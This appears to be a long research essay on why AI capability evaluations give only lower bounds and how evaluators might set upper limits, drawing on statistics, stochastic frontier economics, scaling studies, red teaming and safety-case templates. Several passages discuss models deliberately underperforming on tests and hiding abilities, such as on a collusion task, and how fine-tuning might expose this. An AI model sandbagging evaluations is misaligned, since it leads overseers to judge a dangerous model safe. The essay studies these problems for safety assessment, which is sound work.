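Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. If two valid scores on the same tasks are 50% and 62%, the lower-scoring evaluator's own shortfall is at least 12 points, whatever the value of s. The two teams can compare their methods and change one thing at a time to find out what caused the difference. Two teams that both got 62% have no such difference to investigate, even if both scores are 28 points too low.

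CAISI, for example, warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to differences in instructions, scaffold and token budget. It allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task. If the others' higher scores are valid, they set the joint floor, but CAISI's score is still a useful floor for users with similarly modest token budgets.

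Some disagreements are only noise. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests. AISI's post in May gives 3 of 10. The two figures may come from different versions of the model or different set-ups, but chance is enough to explain the difference. If four successes were spread at random over two sets of ten attempts, they would split 3 to 1 or more unevenly 58% of the time.

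Other disagreements arise because the evaluators measured different things. For example, estimates of how far DeepSeek V4-Pro was behind the best US models range from two to eight months.

| Source of estimate | Basis | Model of similar ability | Apparent lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
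| CAISI | Benchmarks in five fields, some of them private | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

On The Last Ones, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best models for hacking even then. The lag therefore varied between two AISI tests.

CAISI's scores suggest that the choice of tasks also explains much of the gap between its estimate and DeepSeek's. On the GPQA-Diamond questions, DeepSeek V4-Pro got 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 91%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, they got 44% and 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks on which its model did well, or its training may have prepared the model better for well-known public tests than for new ones. CAISI's scaffold may also have suited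 the US models better. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

The difference between AISI's five months and CAISI's eight is harder to interpret. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, including hacking. It estimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's hacking score, 32%, from only some of the tasks, with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens. AISI allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. If AISI ran CAISI's 285 hacking tasks with its own scaffold and budget, the gap between the two institutes' scores would show how much at least one institute's methods had understated the model's capability.

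## What it takes to set an upper limit

Evaluation scores give only a lower bound on a model's full capability, no matter how many evaluators report similar ones. Setting an upper limit requires an assumption about how far the scores could fall below that capability. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers have tried several such assumptions, some much easier to check than others.

### Confidence limits after a run of failures

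Suppose a model makes 60 independent attempts at tasks of one kind and fails every time. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^60. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

Medical researchers often use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at 3/n after n attempts without a success, or 5% here. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence the limit is 7.4%.

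When a drug trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If doctors noticed one case in five, the true rate could be five times the calculated limit. Similarly, if a better scaffold would succeed five times as often as the evaluator's, its success rate could be 24% even though the evaluator's failed all 60 attempts.

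The 60 attempts may also contain less information than they seem to. If the model made ten attempts at each of six tasks, and attempts at the same task always had the same result, the evaluator would have only six independent observations. The upper limit on the share of similar tasks the model could solve would then be 39%. Nguyen and Fithian found that attempts at the same task in METR's data came fairly close to always having the same result.

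A low success rate per attempt may not be reassuring if users can try many times. At a rate of 4.9%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is no more than 5%, an evaluator would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

### When scores stop rising

If attempts failed because they ran out of tokens, the evaluator can raise the budget and test again. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. A low score at such a budget would suggest that the model is weak, because a lack of tokens would no longer be a likely explanation.

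This argument assumes that the curve stays flat beyond the largest budget tested. Suppose 60 runs are still unsolved at 25 million tokens, and none succeeds by 50 million. The evaluator can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of such runs would succeed during that doubling. But if 5% of the remaining runs succeeded in each later doubling, nearly a fifth of them would succeed by 800 million tokens. Some evaluations already use budgets that large. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, to make progress that earlier models could not.

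A plateau with one method is also weak evidence about other methods. Some scores that had levelled off rose again when researchers ran several attempts in parallel. An evaluator can try other methods until those stop helping too. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe such a standard, in which evaluators keep revising their prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement.

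That standard covers only known approaches. Project Naptime's scaffold was new when it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from low to perfect, so evaluators could have met the standard before then and still greatly underestimated the model's ability.

### Frontier models from economics

Economists have a similar problem when they estimate the most that a farm or factory could produce from given inputs. They call this maximum the frontier, and most producers fall short of it. Some early methods drew the frontier above every observation, so one freak harvest or recording error could move it. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, separated luck from inefficiency:

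y = f(x) + v − u, with u ≥ 0.

Here y is output, f(x) is the frontier for inputs x, v is noise that can raise or lower output, and u is the producer's shortfall. On a farm, a storm that destroys a crop lowers v, and poor management raises u. For evaluators testing one model, f(x) would be the ceiling, v the luck in each test, and u the evaluator's shortfall.

The analyst sees only y, but the two kinds of error affect the shape of the data differently. Noise spreads results evenly in both directions, while a few large shortfalls produce a long lower tail. If the analyst assumes a particular distribution for u, they can estimate the average shortfall from how lopsided the data are. Aigner and colleagues mainly used a half-normal distribution, which is the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero. They also worked out the formula for an exponential distribution.

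The estimated ceiling depends on which distribution the analyst chooses for the shortfall. Suppose many evaluators' scores average 60%, and their lopsidedness matches a half-normal shortfall with a scale of 10 points. The average shortfall is then 8 points, which puts the ceiling at 68%. An exponential shortfall with an average of 4.8 points produces the same lopsidedness but puts the ceiling at about 65%. If the exponential version also includes a little more noise, the overall spread is the same too, so the analyst would need a large number of scores to tell the two versions apart.

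Other distributions cause bigger errors. In the earlier example of 100 small faults, each evaluator loses about 25 points, but the scores are spread symmetrically around their average. A frontier model would treat that spread as noise and put the ceiling near the average score, about 25 points too low. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) examines a case in which shortfalls take only certain fixed values but the analyst assumes an exponential distribution. It concludes that the estimated efficiencies and rankings "might be all wrong".

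The method can also put the frontier too low even when the assumed distribution is correct. Aigner and colleagues simulated samples of 50 observations with a true frontier of 1.0. In one set of simulations, the average estimate was 0.88 when shortfalls were large relative to the noise and 0.55 when they were small. Underestimating the frontier for a dangerous capability would make the model look safer than it is.

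No choice of distribution reveals a shortfall that all evaluators share. If they all lose the same 28 points, the distribution of scores shifts down without changing shape. Aigner and colleagues noted that ordinary regression estimates every coefficient correctly except the intercept, which sets the height of the frontier. An upper limit on capability requires that height, and a shared shortfall lowers the estimate of it.

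Analysts can at least report how much their conclusions depend on the assumed distributions. Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, start with a conclusion, such as that a firm achieves at least 80% of its potential output. They then calculate how far the true distributions of noise and shortfall could differ from the assumed ones before the data no longer support that conclusion. The more an analyst relaxes one assumption, the less they can relax the other.

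An evaluator could do the same for a claim that a score is close to the ceiling. However, Acerenza and Rosas keep the frontier they estimated under the original assumptions, even as they relax those assumptions. Their method tests conclusions about how efficient a producer is, so it would not show how far the ceiling might move.

### Estimating a high percentile

Another approach is to look at the best results that many people have obtained with comparable models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,400 more. Many were versions of the same base model that different people had trained further. More than 600 were versions of Llama 3 8B, for example, so the data show what many separate attempts to improve one model achieved.

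Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores for each amount of pre-training compute, the computation used to train the base model. They did this with a pinball loss, which penalises a curve much more for being too low than for being too high. If a score is r above the curve, or −r below it, the loss is

ρ(r) = max(0.98r, −0.02r).

A score 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total loss, and a score 10 points below adds only 0.2. The total is smallest when about 98% of scores are on or below the curve. To remove the sharp corner at r = 0, Zhang and colleagues used a smoothed version, with scores measured from 0 to 1:

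ρ̃(r) = (1/50) × log(1 + e^(50r)) − 0.02r.

One study fitted an S-shaped curve that can rise with the logarithm of compute but never fall. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the estimated 98th-percentile score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

To test the curves, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models scored on or below them. On four of the six benchmarks, this share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But a share of 96% would mean that 4% of the new models scored above the curve, twice as many as intended. Most of the periods were also only three months long.

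The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves provide longer-term evidence, because some came out a year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. Curves fitted to the leaderboard data generally stayed above these models' best scores, with the main exceptions in mathematics.

The mathematics results show how quickly such a limit can become outdated. In a separate analysis of model size, the estimated 98th percentile mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. Much of this improvement may come from better base models, so it does not show that anyone could have raised the earliest models to 94%. But predictions for later models of the same size based on the early curve would have been far too low.

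The 98th percentile is also a poor estimate of the ceiling, because it leaves 2% of models above the curve by design. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the highest score can reflect leaked answers or training aimed at the benchmark. One version of a small Llama model scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks on which the next-best version scored 36%, and they did not investigate why. Ignoring such a result makes sense when planning how much compute to buy, but an attacker would need only one version whose exceptional score reflected real capability.

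Zhang and colleagues warn that the true limit could be higher if a rarely used type of training gives better results. The true limit could also be higher if a flaw in the testing procedure lowered every model's score. They evaluated their additional models with the same procedure as the leaderboard, so such a flaw would have lowered the curve too.

### Clues in solved tasks

When a model solves every task in a test, its score doesn't show how much harder the tasks could have been before it failed, but the way it solved them might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to predict performance on hard tasks from transcripts of successful runs on easy ones.

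The researchers simulated saturation using past results in science, mathematics, coding and hacking. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A task counted as easy if the three best models in the earlier group had all solved it. The prediction methods received only correct solutions to easy tasks and the known abilities of the earlier models. The researchers then compared each prediction with the new model's ability on the remaining tasks, as estimated by item response theory, a statistical method that estimates model ability and task difficulty together.

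The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares transcripts from two models and judges which model is more capable. Its mean squared error over 16 new models was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier group. Taking square roots, the typical error was about 0.5 units of ability, down from 1.2 for the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed no progress from one half-year to the next.

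Pairwise judging was clearly better than the baseline in coding and hacking, but the improvements in science and mathematics were not statistically significant. Removing the model's reasoning from the transcripts roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, hacking and science. This matters for closed models because developers usually hide these models' reasoning. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models in a coding test without reasoning text.

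The judge did much worse on reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and were absent from the earlier group. It underestimated the mathematical ability of five new reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these five, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37.

An evaluator could add an allowance for past errors to a prediction and use the result as an upper limit. An allowance based on ordinary models would have been far too small for the first reasoning models. The method also predicts how a model would score in a normal test with harder tasks, and that score would be only a lower bound on the model's capability. If the harder test used a weak scaffold, even an accurate prediction would understate the model's capability.

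### Using a strong team to limit what users can do

For misuse, a developer needs an upper limit only on what users can achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer could set one with a red team, a group of people who try to get dangerous performance from the model. If U is the class of methods available to the users of concern and b is their budget, the developer wants to show that

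C(M, U, b) ≤ S(M, e),

where e is the best method the red team found.

The inequality requires the team to find a method that works at least as well as the users' best. Having more resources than the users does not guarantee this. If the team can use every method in U and has a larger budget, its ceiling is at least as high as theirs, but its best score may be well below its own ceiling.

Redwood Research suggests judging a red team by comparing its labour and skills with those of the people it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. But the team would be a poor stand-in for the much larger community that develops new methods in public. If each searcher independently had a 1% chance of finding some crucial trick, 100 contractors would have a 63% chance of finding it, and 10,000 members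 of the public would almost certainly find it.

The contractors can use anything the public publishes, so they may keep up with lone attackers if they repeat their tests. Redwood Research therefore limits the argument to a stationary deployment, in which the model and its environment are fixed. The developer tests the model under present conditions and again when scaffolds or training methods improve. This works only if the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. Once anyone can download the model, the developer would need to predict what the whole research community might do with it.

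The red team's result can also be too low because the model performs better for users than in the test. It might be averse to harmful tasks, imitate human methods that suit it poorly, or underperform on purpose. Developers can reduce the effect of aversion by testing a "helpful-only" version trained to comply with all requests. They can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself to remove deliberate underperformance.

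According to Redwood Research, for the fine-tuning to work, the model must underperform on the training tasks if it would underperform on the test tasks, the training must penalise it for doing so, and the penalty must change its behaviour. A small set of tasks may not meet the first condition. Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between training and testing. If the model hides its ability only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training will not penalise it for doing so.

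The second condition can fail when people supply the examples. In one set of machine-learning tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might do worse than it would with its own approach. Reinforcement learning could reward the better approach, but only if the model tries it during training.

Researchers can test elicitation on models with deliberately hidden abilities, as in the password experiment. Redwood Research points out that such tests can show only whether a method recovers abilities the researchers already know how to observe. Nobody could build a test around an ability that no known method can bring out.

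### Arguing that a model is incapable

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer could combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case for hacking. The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it lacks the necessary ability, even without safeguards. The developer supports the claim in several steps:

1. Identify the easiest ways the model could cause serious harm. One example is helping someone without technical skills to attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
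2. Choose practice tasks that represent the skills needed, and use human results to set a score at which the model would give real help.
3. Test the model in each relevant way, such as working alone, working with human guidance, or helping volunteers.
4. Show that it stays below the threshold and that the evaluators elicited its ability well enough for the attackers in question.

Testing the easiest attacks first saves work, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This argument no longer works for the strongest models' hacking ability, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have taken over AISI's hardest simulated network. It could still apply to weaker models or to other abilities.

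The difficulty of setting an upper limit arises in Step 4. Goemans and colleagues divide weak elicitation into ordinary lack of rigour and deliberate underperformance by the model. They suggest evidence against each, including independent reviews of the transcripts, records of fine-tuning, and checks for sudden departures from the trend of earlier models. They leave the claim that these two categories cover every important cause "as an assumption unsupported by evidence".

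They also list ways the evidence could mislead. People who discover better methods may keep them secret, and a state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on. They propose addressing both problems by setting the threshold conservatively, so that somewhat better elicitation in the real world would not produce a dangerous model.

Each claim in the template is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could give each claim a probability. Suppose the case depends on five claims, each 90% likely to be true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%. Otherwise, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If any claim were false, the case would no longer show that the model was safe, though the model might still be safe.

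### Choosing a safety margin

An evaluator can turn a lower bound into an upper limit by adding a safety margin equal to the largest shortfall they consider plausible. In an invented example, a developer will add safeguards if a model's ceiling could be 60% or higher on a set of dangerous tasks. Five evaluators' scores are within 2 points of one another, and the highest is at most 36% after allowing for sampling error. The ceiling is below 60% if the best evaluator's shortfall is less than 24 points.

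The table compares three ways of choosing the margin.

| Basis for the margin | Margin | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the five scores | 2 points | 38% | Ordinary safeguards |
| Largest gain from fine-tuning 19 earlier models | 21 points | 57% | Ordinary safeguards |
| Largest gain from fine-tuning the same models and raising their token budgets | 28 points | 64% | Extra safeguards |

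The first margin is unsound because, like the estimate from five agreeing scores in the previous section, it leaves out the shared shortfall.

The other two margins come from tests of what happens when evaluators remove a shared limit, and they also have a statistical basis. If the new model is no different in kind from the 19 earlier ones, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest gain, so there is a 5% chance that the new model's gain will exceed the largest seen so far. With only five earlier models, the chance would be 17%.

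However, AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones do, so the new model may well gain more than past models did. Each past gain is also only the difference between two methods' scores, and the better method may itself have understated what the model could do. Even the 28-point margin could therefore be too small.

To set an upper limit on a time horizon, it makes more sense to multiply the estimate than to add to it. AISI's larger token budget lengthened the leading models' estimated hacking horizon about sevenfold, so tripling the earlier estimate would have set the limit too low.

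A large margin can lead developers to add safeguards to models that don't need them. With a margin of 28 points, the developer in the example would add safeguards to any model that scored 32% or more, including some with ceilings of 35%. More research on the shared shortfall could justify a smaller margin or show that the present one is too small, but testing more outside teams with the same access would not.

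A margin may also need to cover improvements that developers make before the next test. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both included a safety buffer for this purpose. The idea is that less dangerous abilities appear first and give the developer time to act. Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning signs and the dangerous ability could appear together, for example after a single improvement in elicitation.

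### Are probabilistic limits good enough?

Some evaluation researchers accept that testing will never guarantee what a model cannot do, but think it could set a probabilistic limit. They would measure how scores rise with the money, staff time and compute that evaluators spend on elicitation, then predict what someone could achieve with ten or a hundred times as much, allowing for better methods in future. If the upper end of the prediction's 95% range crossed a threshold, the developer would treat the model as dangerous. The researchers would also check past predictions and widen the range if too many had failed. If scores followed no reliable pattern, that would be a reason for more caution.

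Barnett and Thiergart think the elicitation problem is a fundamental limit of behavioural testing that more thorough tests cannot overcome. Other sceptics expect the probabilistic approach to end in an expert judgement that the risk is acceptably low. They think such a judgement would be useful but would not solve the problem.

Both sides agree that failed tests alone do not set an upper limit. Researchers who are hopeful about setting one also assume that future gaps between test scores and actual capability will resemble past gaps closely enough to predict. This assumption is reasonable when the model is similar to its predecessors, the users of concern have modest resources, and the developer can withdraw access if a prediction fails. It is much weaker when the attacker is a state, the model is of a new type, anyone can download the model, or the model might underperform on purpose.

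Checking past predictions helps, but a good overall record can hide failures that occur together. If a forecaster's 95% limits were well calibrated, about one in twenty would turn out too low. Those failures could be spread over many years or all occur when developers introduce a new kind of model. In the transcript study, the judge underestimated all five of the first reasoning models it assessed in mathematics.
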